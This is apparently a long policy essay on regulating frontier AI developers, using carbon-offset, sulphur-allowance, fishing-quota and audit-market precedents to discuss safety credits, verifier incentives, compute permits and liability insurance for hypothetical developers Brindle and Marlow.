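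AI Futures Project proposes to avoid the argument by making developers publish whatever they do with the compute they set aside for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its products would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Suppose a $50 million experiment would earn Brindle $200 million if it kept the results secret, but only $20 million if its rivals could copy them at once. Brindle would not run it on its safety compute. Auditors would mainly check that the work was public and would not have to decide what it was for.

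The requirement would start at about 5 percent of a developer's compute, low enough that little would be lost if the developer used all of it to make models more capable. Developers would publish their results and code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure developers published any progress on capabilities. If this worked, the government could raise the requirement to about 25 percent.

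The main drawback of requiring publication is that developers might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to their newest models. AI Futures Project is unsure how much publication to require. It considers private safety research a competitive alternative, with auditors judging the research's purpose and its likely benefit to the company's products. Publication also doesn't ensure that the work is good, since a developer that resented the rule could run enormous, pointless experiments and publish them all.

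AI Futures Project does not propose trading, but compute spent on published safety research may be the easiest thing to turn into a safety credit. Each credit could represent 10²⁴ FLOP of this compute. If the requirement were 25 percent, a developer at 30 percent could sell its surplus to one at 20 percent. Trading these credits would do less harm than trading credits for test results, because everyone can read the research, whoever does it. Still, research on Brindle's models might miss a flaw that only Marlow's models have. Some developers also publish safety research already, so the scheme would have to require more than they do now.

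### How many carbon credits were real

Carbon offsets are the largest test so far of credits that depend on additionality. An offset is a credit for reducing emissions where no cap applies, for instance by protecting a forest that someone would otherwise have cut down. Christoph mentions "questionable offsets" among the failings of carbon markets.

Thales West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, studied 26 forest projects in six countries. They compared forest loss in each project with loss in a combination of similar unprotected areas, and found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen of the 26 projects had enough information to count credits. By their own forecasts, those 18 could have produced up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues estimated that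 only 5.4 million, or 6 percent, would have represented real reductions.

The main fault was that the projects' baselines, their predictions of how much forest would disappear without them, were much higher than the losses in the comparison areas. Verra, the largest certifier of these projects, disputed the study's choice of comparison areas.

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Benedict Probst and colleagues (2024) reviewed a wider range of schemes, including United Nations and voluntary ones. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar work that had not earned credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimated that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions.

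| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction |
| Better forest management | No significant reduction |

West worked on both the review and the forest study, so the two are not independent, and the projects were not a random sample of the market. But the pattern makes sense, because a factory can meter how much HFC-23 it destroys, and few factories would pay to destroy it without a reward. A wind farm may produce as much electricity as its owner claims and still deserve no credits if the owner would have built it anyway.

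Sellers could cheat even with the industrial gases. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that Russian plants had produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. An AI developer that earned credits for fixing flaws would similarly have a reason to leave some in early versions of its systems.

If safety credits did no better than the offsets in the review, at most 48 of Brindle's 300 credits would represent real improvements. Marlow would use the other 252 to excuse a risk that nobody had reduced. Researchers would also find the mistake harder to detect. West and colleagues could compare protected forests with similar unprotected ones, but there are too few frontier developers for a convincing comparison with Brindle.

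### When the seller pays the verifier

In offset markets, the company that runs a project normally chooses and pays the auditor who checks it. The seller of a credit wants a generous result, and the buyer has little reason to object. Unlike a buyer of bad wheat, Marlow loses nothing if Brindle's credits are worthless, as long as the regulator accepts them.

Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from each of ten developers, and one of them, Brindle, threatens to leave unless it gets a lenient test. Refusing would cost the verifier $2 million a year, but agreeing would put all $20 million at risk if a regulator could withdraw its licence. Even a 10 percent chance of detection should therefore be enough to keep it honest. But if all ten developers want leniency, an honest verifier loses all of its business anyway. The threat of losing its licence then doesn't deter it, because it couldn't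 make a living by keeping the licence and staying honest.

This problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers. A verifier with only two clients loses half its income if one leaves, so the chance of detection has to be at least 50 percent.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor and send the auditor's report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half of the plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year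 auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

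The pollution limits and penalties stayed the same during the experiment by Duflo and colleagues. But the regulator could already order a plant to close, and accurate reports presumably made that threat more believable. The experiment does not show which changes to the auditors' terms mattered most, because most of them were introduced together. Auditing factories is also easier than auditing AI, because an engineer can return to a chimney and take another reading, whereas a developer may have changed its model since the first test.

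### Private regulators under public supervision

Many proposals for AI would keep private verifiers but have a public body supervise them. Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets in which the government would license private regulators, from which developers would have to buy oversight, and revoke the licence of any regulator that missed the government's targets. An earlier paper on the idea, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), concludes that these markets would need "careful design and robust government oversight" and would not be suitable everywhere.

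Ball (2025) proposes voluntary certification that would shield participating developers from liability when customers misuse their models. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, a summary on LessWrong, a government commission would license private bodies to publish technical standards and audit each developer about once a year. A body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards, and the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

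The summary compares this to the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Each company there has a "nominated adviser", which confirms that the company meets the admission rules and must tell the exchange about breaches. The company also pays the adviser, so the adviser has the same conflict of interest.

If Brindle expects to pay $30 million a year to people harmed by its customers' misuse, it should be willing to pay up to that much each year for the protection Ball's certificate provides. That protection would be worthless if courts never awarded such damages, so the reward for using private certifiers would come entirely from public law. Brindle could not sell the protection to Marlow, because it applies only to the developer that passed the audit.

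Voluntary certification does not bind a developer that would rather risk being sued. An article in Lawfare therefore proposes that Congress require every AI company above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Congress would also create an agency to supervise the organisation. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that appears to describe the same plan, would give each member company a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Safety staff from the companies would help write the audit rules, and industry funding would let the organisation pay market salaries.

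The post acknowledges that companies might capture such a body, but argues that they can capture any regulator. A credit market could change companies' motives slightly. Brindle would want a strict baseline so that more developers would need its credits, while Marlow would want a lenient one. But both would want easy tests, which would give Brindle more credits to sell and leave Marlow fewer to buy.

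### How to pay a private regulator

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay the regulators in a regulatory market. In the model, a good regulator invests in skilled staff and detects an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a bad one saves the money and detects nothing. Companies see which kind they face before deciding how careful to be. A company that skips safety work moves faster, but a regulator that catches it slows it down.

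Companies in the model may always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when their regulator is good. Regulators and companies gradually copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

The government can pay the regulators either a "bounty", which a regulator gets only for catching unsafe companies, or a "vigilant" incentive, which every regulator gets but must return if it lets an unsafe company through. The table applies the formulas of Bova and colleagues to their main example, in which being a good regulator costs 1 and the government pays 1.2.

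| How companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: bad regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: bad regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row is the important one. If good regulators make companies behave, they catch nobody and earn no bounties. They have spent 1 and received nothing, so they would do better to stop investing, and the companies would then become unsafe again. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because good regulators would still have nobody to catch. The vigilant payment rewards good regulators for the violations they prevented, and bad regulators have to give the money back.

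In general, a good regulator does better in the last row if

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

Here g is the government's payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of a bad and a good regulator without that payment, and p_l is a bad regulator's chance of detecting an unsafe company. In the example, this means g must exceed 1.

With vigilant payments, the model still moves between safe and unsafe periods, though it spends much more time in the safe ones than it does with bounties. When companies are always safe, a bad regulator earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe companies can return. When companies are never safe, a good regulator still earns no more than a bad one, because it misses too many unsafe companies.

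Bova and colleagues also compared regulatory markets with a government that inspects companies itself. Assuming it detects violations as well as a good private regulator, the government deters all unsafe behaviour in the cases where society would want companies to be safe. But it also slows companies down when the risks are low and society would prefer speed. Private regulators mostly avoid this because investing in detection stops being profitable. This is an advantage only if excessive regulation is a serious problem, and Bova and colleagues find that it stops being an important concern when the harm to outsiders is large, for example 20 percent of the benefit from having the technology sooner. In Brindle's case, the expected harm to outsiders is greater than the value of the project.

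Another assumption, that the government finds out when a regulator has missed something, matters more to the role of the state. Suppose the government discovers only a fraction d of these failures. A bad regulator then keeps its payment the rest of the time, and a good one does better only if g is greater than 1/d. If officials discover one failure in five, the payment must be more than five times the cost of being a good regulator, instead of just above it. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently. In Gujarat, the engineers who repeated the auditors' measurements did this job.

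The model is only theoretical and leaves out collusion between companies and regulators, but the warning about bounties also applies to reputation. Bova and colleagues point out that if verifiers win more work by becoming famous for exposing unsafe companies, they face the same incentives as they would under a bounty.

### The new laws in California and Illinois

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on private verifiers. SB 813 is the closer of the two to Ball's proposal. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI risks.

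SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's competence. A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. However, a developer that is unhappy with the result can still choose a different verifier the next year.

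The bill lost its main incentive in the legislature. An early version gave developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a verifier had certified their model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Using a verifier is also voluntary, so a developer can skip the audit without penalty and gets little certain benefit from passing one.

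The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether AI companies' internal controls comply with state law. From January 2029 they must register with the same agency. It can remove them for violations, after giving them notice and a chance to respond, and can refer them to the Attorney General. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have made them wait a year after the audit before taking such a job. The agency investigates after someone reports misconduct, and neither law requires it to repeat the auditors' tests.

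Illinois instead requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act applies to frontier models, which an earlier Senate version of the bill defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*). From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will need a yearly compliance audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

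| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a verifier? | No | No | Yes, if large enough |
| Who licenses the verifier? | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency, through a register | Unclear; the developer retains an independent third party |
| Who can revoke the licence? | The same agency | The same agency, after notice | Unclear |
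| Is anything tradable? | No | No | No |

Neither California nor Illinois has adopted the terms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Developers in both states can still choose their auditors, and the auditors' income still comes from the companies they audit. The rules on independence should at least prevent the most blatant abuses.

The audits also could not easily support a credit market. In California, organisations applying to become verifiers propose their own tests and metrics, so two of them could score the same model in different units. The Illinois law shares much of its design with California's existing transparency law (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, 2026), which requires each developer to write its own safety framework. If the Illinois auditors mainly check whether developers follow their own frameworks, Brindle and Marlow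 could both pass with very different levels of safety, and neither would have a surplus to sell.

A state could add a common baseline and require developers below it to buy credits, but it would also need much larger penalties. If Illinois treated Marlow's failure to buy 300 credits as a single first violation, Marlow could pay a fine of at most $1 million and save $239 million.

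## Who owns a permit and who may change the cap

Brindle needs 1,000 permits for its run and has 600. Before it pays $400 million for the other 400, it will want to know that they are genuine, that the seller has not also sold them to Marlow, that it could recover them or their value if they were stolen, and that they will still be valid when the run begins. Buyers in older permit markets have had problems with all four.

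### Two legal answers

American law gives holders of sulphur dioxide allowances very little protection against the government. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, an allowance is a "limited authorization" to emit and "does not constitute a property right", and the United States may terminate or limit it. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but the statute's wording leaves a power company little basis for claiming compensation if Congress cancels its allowances.

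Holders have more protection against each other. A transfer takes effect only when both parties have signed and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has recorded it, which makes it hard to sell the same allowance twice. Companies can also go to court over who is entitled to an allowance. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled that federal courts could hear such a dispute between Ormet, an aluminium producer, and its electricity supplier.

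An English court considered the status of European carbon allowances after a theft. In January 2010 an employee of the flooring company Armstrong gave away his login details when he replied to an email that appeared to come from the German carbon registry. Within hours the thief had moved 21,000 of Armstrong's allowances to the British account of Winnington, a trading company. Winnington paid €267,645 for them and resold them almost at once for a profit of €4,855. Nobody knew who the thief was, so Armstrong sued Winnington.

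In *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012), the High Court of England and Wales treated carbon emission allowances as property. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court relied on three facts: the law exempts the holder of an allowance from a fine, the holder can transfer this exemption, and the exemption has value. A compute permit would pass the same test in a country that fined developers for training without one.

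Winnington had to pay Armstrong because it had ignored warning signs. It had asked the seller for identity documents and confirmation that the allowances came from the seller's own account, then paid without getting a full answer. An honest and careful buyer would have owed Armstrong nothing. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), pointed out that an EU regulation also gives good title to anyone who buys in good faith, even if the seller had none. This makes trading safer, but victims of theft may find that an innocent stranger now owns their allowances.

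| Claim by a holder | US sulphur allowance | EU allowance in the English court |
|---|---|---|
| Against a buyer who ignored signs of theft | The statute does not settle it | Armstrong won |
| Against a buyer in good faith | The statute does not settle it | The holder would lose |
| Against the government for tightening the cap | No property right to rely on | The court did not decide this |

The two approaches are compatible, because Congress was protecting the government from claims by holders, while the English judge was deciding a dispute between two companies. A law on compute permits could treat them as property in cases of theft and still let the government cancel them without compensation.

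EU law leaves the legal nature of emissions allowances to the member states. In *Legal nature of EU ETS allowances*, Ballesteros, Wemaere and colleagues (2019) found that some states treat allowances as property, some as official permissions and others as a mixture. The European Court of Auditors asked for a clearer definition in 2015, but the Commission replied that the market had grown and matured without one. The 2019 study supports that reply, since it also reported that finding buyers and sellers had not been a major problem. Traders seem to accept uncertainty about a permit's legal status as long as they can tell who holds it.

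### Thefts from the carbon registries

Each European country originally ran its own carbon registry, and some were less secure than others. The British registry accepted logins only from a computer with a particular digital certificate, while the German one required only a username and password. Sartor describes the attacks that followed the theft from Armstrong in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (2011). In November 2010 thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian account of the cement company Holcim, and in January 2011 they attacked the registries of five countries.

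Thieves stole an estimated 2 million allowances in the January attacks, less than 0.02 percent of those in circulation, according to the Commission's answers to questions reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011). Cedrec's *Brussels hacked off* puts their value at about €30 million. The Commission suspended transfers between accounts throughout the EU, then let each registry resume normal operations after reviewing its security, as it announced for Spain's registry (European Commission, 2011). Futures trading, which made up most of the market, continued.

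A register can show where stolen permits are without giving anyone the authority to return them. Every allowance had a serial number and none could leave the registry system, so officials could in principle trace the stolen ones. But when Holcim asked the Commission to freeze its allowances, the Commission replied that it had no power to block them, because they were still valid for compliance, and that recovering them was a matter for national authorities. Holcim, which put its unrecovered loss at about €15 million, sued the Commission. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all 13 grounds of its final appeal in *Holcim (Romania) v Commission* (2016), according to Carbon Pulse.

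The EU had approved minimum security standards before the January attacks, but Sartor found that only half of the member states had adopted them by then. The EU later replaced the national registries with a single one and required a second form of identification at login. By 2015, the auditors found that reported incidents had fallen markedly.

### Tax fraud with genuine permits

The thefts were small compared with a fraud involving value-added tax (VAT), which sellers collect from buyers and pass on to the state. Suppose a fraudster in France bought €10 million of allowances from a German company and paid no VAT because the sale crossed a border. He then resold the allowances to a French company for €10 million plus €2 million in VAT, kept the €2 million and disappeared. The French company reclaimed the €2 million from the tax office, as businesses are allowed to do, although the tax office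 had never received it.

EUbusiness' *Tax fraud loses EU carbon trading billions* reports the police agency Europol's estimate that governments lost about €5 billion to tax fraud in EU carbon trading, more than 150 times the value of the allowances stolen in January 2011. France alone lost €1.6 billion, according to Proto Thema's *How the pollution rights scam of the century was set up* (2024). Europol thought fraud accounted for up to 90 percent of trading in some countries. Trading fell by up to 90 percent in France, Britain, Spain and the Netherlands after they changed their tax rules, so heavy trading does not always mean that a permit market is healthy.

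The main fix was the "reverse charge", which makes the buyer responsible for the VAT, so a fraudulent seller has none to steal. Countries could choose whether to adopt it, and EUobserver reported in 2015 that EU auditors still considered the market at risk. By late 2017 most countries applied it to domestic trades in allowances, according to *Fiscal treatment of emission allowances*.

### What a different register could have prevented

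Some people would rather trust a private registry or a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update under common rules. In 2010 traders discovered that some offset credits were circulating in the European market even though a Hungarian company had already used them. The Hungarian government had resold them, and said it had warned the buyer not to use them in that market again. A blockchain might have prevented this, because software can make a used credit impossible to transfer. The EU achieved much the same thing with ordinary databases, by requiring registries to move used credits to an account from which nobody may sell them.

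Neither kind of register would have stopped the VAT fraud, since the allowances were genuine and the fraudsters owned them. A blockchain would not have stopped the theft from Armstrong either. The thief had the owner's login details, so his instructions would have looked valid. Blockchain transfers are also usually harder to reverse. A private registry might have had better security, and its contracts could have let it freeze disputed permits until an arbitrator ruled on them. But Winnington had already sold the allowances and taken the money, so Armstrong needed someone who could make Winnington pay.

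A secure register does not limit supply unless everyone has to use it. Unlike a bitcoin, a compute permit stands for something outside the ledger. Brindle could run its chips without making an entry, and if it reported a false FLOP count, the software would store it as securely as a true one.

### Promises that governments may want to break

Whether a permit keeps its value next year depends mostly on the government that issues it. Suppose Brindle could spend $300 million on better safeguards that, under Christoph's risk multiplier, would reduce the number of permits it needs by 200 a year for two years. At $1 million a permit, the safeguards save $400 million and are worth buying. If the government then issues so many permits that the price falls to $500,000, the safeguards save only $200 million and Brindle loses $100 million. A developer that expects this will not make the investment.

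The government could reassure developers by promising never to raise the cap and by giving them permanent permits that it can't cancel without compensation, but tightening the cap would then be expensive. Cancelling 6,500 of 10,000 permits would cost $6.5 billion at $1 million each, and more if the government had to compensate holders for several years of lost permits. Permits without these protections would avoid this expense, but the government could cancel them or reduce their value by issuing more whenever it liked.

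In spring 2006, new figures showed that companies in the European carbon market had emitted about 4 percent less in 2005 than their allowances permitted. The price of an allowance fell from about €30 to less than €15 within weeks. Companies could not carry surplus allowances into the next phase, so the price was close to zero in 2007. Companies that had cut their emissions in the hope of selling allowances had largely wasted their money.

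A larger surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis. According to the European Commission's *Report on the functioning of the European carbon market* (2017), the Commission was considering action on "a growing surplus" by 2012, and a year later the surplus exceeded 2 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions. The EU then tightened the market without compensating anyone. It withheld 900 million allowances from auctions between 2014 and 2016, later placed them and many others in a reserve, and cancelled about 2.5 billion from the reserve in 2023. Companies had not yet received any of these allowances, so nobody lost property, and existing holders gained because allowances became scarcer. The EU is also free to sell more. In 2023 it decided to raise €20 billion for energy projects, partly by bringing forward auctions planned for later years.

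New Zealand's fishing quotas had the opposite problem. When the government introduced tradable quotas in 1986, each one gave its owner the right to catch a fixed number of tonnes every year. If fish turned out to be scarcer than expected, the government had to buy quotas back. It had already spent about NZ$42 million retiring some 15,000 tonnes when the scheme began. Scientists then realized that orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish, was much scarcer than they had thought. In 1990, after negotiating a transition with the industry, the government turned the quotas into percentages of a total that it could change. The limit for the largest orange roughy fishery fell from about 38,000 tonnes in the late 1980s to about 13,000 in the mid-1990s. The owner of a 10 percent share would have gone from 3,800 tonnes a year to 1,300.

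The American sulphur market shows why it matters who can change a cap. Congress had limited new allowances to 8.90 million tons a year from 2000. In 2005 the EPA tried to tighten the scheme by requiring plants in eastern states, from 2010, to surrender at least two allowances for each ton they emitted. A federal court ruled in 2008 that Congress had not given the agency authority to weaken the allowances in this way. The EPA then reached its goal through separate rules, which required plants to reduce emissions and did not accept the old allowances. An allowance had cost more than $1,000 in late 2005, but by 2012 it was almost worthless, and its holder had no property right on which to base a claim.

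### A cap that changes every year

A compute cap would need much larger changes than these. Because algorithms keep improving, an authority might have to cut the cap by 45 to 81 percent a year to keep capability constant. No government could afford to buy back permanent permits at that rate.

Permits that expire after a year avoid the problem, because the government can issue fewer the next year without taking anything away. Developers might rush to use their permits before they expire, and would know little about how many they could get in later years. This uncertainty is less harmful for AI training than for power stations, because equipment that removes sulphur from smoke takes many years to pay for itself, while Brindle's run lasts 100 days. The uncertainty would matter more to a company deciding whether to build a data centre.

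The government could instead give developers permanent shares of a changing total, as New Zealand does with its fishing catch. Suppose Brindle owns 10 percent of a cap that falls from 10,000 permits to 1,250 over two years. Its allowance falls from 1,000 permits to 125. If algorithms have improved as quickly as the cap has fallen, 125 permits are still enough to train the same model. A share also protects Brindle from a government that wants to punish it alone. But today's leading developers would keep their position indefinitely, and a newcomer would have to buy permits from its competitors.

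Annual auctions would treat newcomers and established developers alike, but they would also give the government a reason to sell too many permits. If 10,000 permits would sell for $1 million each and 12,000 would sell for $900,000 each, selling the extra 2,000 would bring in another $800 million.

The best compromise is probably to auction one-year permits, with the legislature setting the range of possible cuts in advance and an agency choosing a figure within it. If the range were 45 to 81 percent, developers would know that the next cap after one of 10,000 permits would be between 1,900 and 5,500. That is a wide range, but a government that promised a narrower one might have to break its promise. A private issuer could make a firmer promise, because its members could sue it for breach of contract. But if the members also voted on the cap, they would have to agree to shrink their own businesses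 every year.

### When a few developers hold most of the permits

Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly, a market dominated by a few companies. In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), the economist Robert Hahn modeled how such dominance affects permit trading, assuming that one large firm can influence the price and all the others accept it. If the large firm receives more permits than it needs, it sells too few, to keep the price high. If it receives fewer than it needs, it buys too few, to keep the price low. The distortion disappears only if the firm receives exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market, and a regulator is unlikely to know that number.

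Suppose Brindle has 1,600 permits it does not need. It must sell every permit at the same price, which is almost $2 million if it offers only a few and falls by $100,000 for every 100 it offers.

| Permits sold | Price of each | Brindle's revenue | Permits left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | $400,000 | $640 million | 0 |
| 1,300 | $700,000 | $910 million | 300 |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion | 600 |
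| 700 | $1.3 million | $910 million | 900 |

Brindle does best by selling 1,000 permits and leaving 600 unused, although its rivals would have paid up to about $420 million for those 600.

Brindle could have an even stronger reason to hoard permits. In 1989 the economists Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder showed that a firm might keep permits from its competitors to raise their costs. If Marlow needs 1,000 permits to train a model that would take $1.5 billion of profit from Brindle, Brindle would rather give up $1 billion in permit sales than let Marlow train it. Power companies had less reason to do this in the sulphur market because it had many participants, and most sold electricity in different areas.

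Even someone who mainly wants less AI training has reason to worry about hoarding if companies can save permits for later years. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances in this way. If a training scheme did the same, Brindle could save its 600 permits for two years and, at the rate of algorithmic progress assumed above, train a model that would need 4,800 permits today. Sulphur allowances did not become more powerful when companies saved them. Permits that expire would remove this danger, but Brindle could still hoard them within the year.

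Congress left competition law in force for trading in sulphur allowances. Bornstein and Bedi suggest giving fewer free permits to companies that act as monopolists. California limits how many carbon allowances a company and its affiliates may hold in total. For such a limit to work, someone has to find out who really controls each account, which may require the power to demand company records.

### Free permits or auctions

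Bornstein and Bedi favour free permits because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them, which they call "AI leakage". Whether free permits would keep Brindle at home depends on whether it would still get them after leaving. A power plant that closed under the sulphur programme kept its allowances. On the same terms, Brindle could move abroad and sell its permits every year. European law is stricter. Ballesteros and colleagues describe a case involving the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered allowances issued after an operator had stopped work at an installation without telling the authorities, and held that they did not count as allowances. Bornstein and Bedi's formula would also discourage moving, because it ties free permits to a company's current output.

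If permits were worth $1 million each, giving developers 10,000 of them free would be a gift of $10 billion a year. Frank (2020), in *The EU Emission Trading System*, estimates that European companies with more free allowances than they needed made over €25 billion from 2008 to 2015. She directs a group that campaigns for stricter carbon markets, so other estimates may be lower. Free allocation is also hard to end. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) notes that auctions are officially the normal method and free allocation is temporary, yet free allowances still made up more than 40 percent of the total.

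The sulphur programme gave new power plants almost no free allowances after 2000, so they had to buy them. A new AI developer in that position would depend on its rivals for permits unless the government held regular auctions. Christoph's plan to pay for audits in emerging economies also depends on auction revenue.

An auction does not remove market power. A dominant developer might bid for fewer permits than it wants, to keep the price down, or for more than it needs, to shut out a rival. California limits each regulated company to 25 percent of the allowances in a carbon auction. With five frontier developers, the same limit would let four of them buy every permit, leaving the fifth with none.

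## What AI liability insurance needs from the law

A liability policy covers only what its holder owes to others, and public law largely determines who owes what. The law also affects whether the insurer has the money to pay claims and whether a developer wants a policy.

### From an accident to a payment

Suppose a hospital uses Brindle's model to manage its records, and the model deletes the allergy warnings of several thousand patients. Some of the patients are given drugs they are allergic to, and their losses total $80 million. Brindle's liability policy pays up to $50 million after Brindle has paid the first $5 million.

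Somebody first needs a legal claim against Brindle. The hospital's own claim may be small, because developers limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the hospital paid Brindle $2 million over that period on similar terms, it can recover at most $2 million.

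The patients never agreed to those terms, but they can sue only if the law gives them a claim. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person in Britain has to prove that the developer was negligent. A revised EU directive counts software as a product, so claimants don't have to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Legislatures can also take claims away, as the US Congress did in 1996 when it shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Websites therefore had little reason to insure against those lawsuits. Moody's Analytics thinks this shield may be less useful to AI companies because they help to create the content, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

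A court then decides whether the model caused the injuries and how much compensation is due, or the two sides settle based on what they expect a court to decide. Suppose the patients win the full $80 million.

Brindle now has to show that its policy covers this debt. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that coverage usually depends on the kind of legal claim, whatever technology was involved. If the patients sue over faulty software, the claim may fall under Brindle's professional liability policy, while a claim over a breach of privacy may fall under a cyber policy with different limits. The policy's wording also matters, because an exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output removes more cover than one for claims "for" AI output. American insurers generally have to file their standard wording with state insurance commissioners, and courts interpret it when the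 parties disagree. In February 2026, for example, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over addictive social media.

Even a valid claim is worth little if the insurer refuses to pay or has no money. The drug company Merck spent more than six years trying to recover about $1.4 billion after a 2017 cyberattack because its insurers argued that their exclusion for acts of war applied. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. An insurer can also run out of money. Suppose one with $200 million sells $50 million policies to 100 companies that all use the same model. It could collect premiums for years and look profitable, then owe $5 billion because of one defect. Customers can't easily find out how many such policies their insurer has sold, so public supervisors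 require insurers to hold capital against the claims they may have to pay.

If every step goes well, the patients receive $50 million from the insurer and $30 million from Brindle.

| Step | What has to be settled | Where public law acts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to claim | Does Brindle owe the patients anything? | Liability rules |
| Claim to judgment | Did the model cause the harm, and how much is it worth? | Courts |
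| Judgment to insured loss | Does the policy cover this debt? | Approval of wording; courts that interpret it |
| Insured loss to payment | Can the insurer pay, and will it? | Solvency supervision; courts that enforce the contract |

Private parties can replace some of this. An arbitrator could decide whether the policy covers the debt, and Brindle's customers could refuse to deal with it unless it buys insurance, as business customers routinely do with other suppliers. But the patients have no contract with Brindle, so they cannot make it attend arbitration.

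### Why a company may not insure against ruin

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that parties who can't pay in full for the harm they cause have less reason to buy insurance, as well as less reason to take care, so the companies that most need cover may not want it.

Suppose Marlow, like Brindle, has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. Marlow can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is 0.1 percent of $10 billion, or $10 million a year. An insurer offering full cover would expect to pay out 0.1 percent of $100 billion, so it would have to charge $100 million a year plus its own costs. Marlow would pay at least ten times its own expected loss, mostly to protect other people.

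Buying less cover does not help Marlow. If it bought a $10 billion policy, it would still owe the victims $90 billion after the insurer paid, and would lose everything it owned. Only cover above $90 billion would save any of its assets.

The calculation is different for smaller losses. If Marlow has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $2 billion, it expects to lose $20 million a year, the same amount an insurer would expect to pay. A cautious company might pay $25 million a year to avoid the uncertainty. Shavell's argument therefore predicts voluntary demand for cover against losses that a company could survive, but little demand for cover against losses several times larger than the company's worth.

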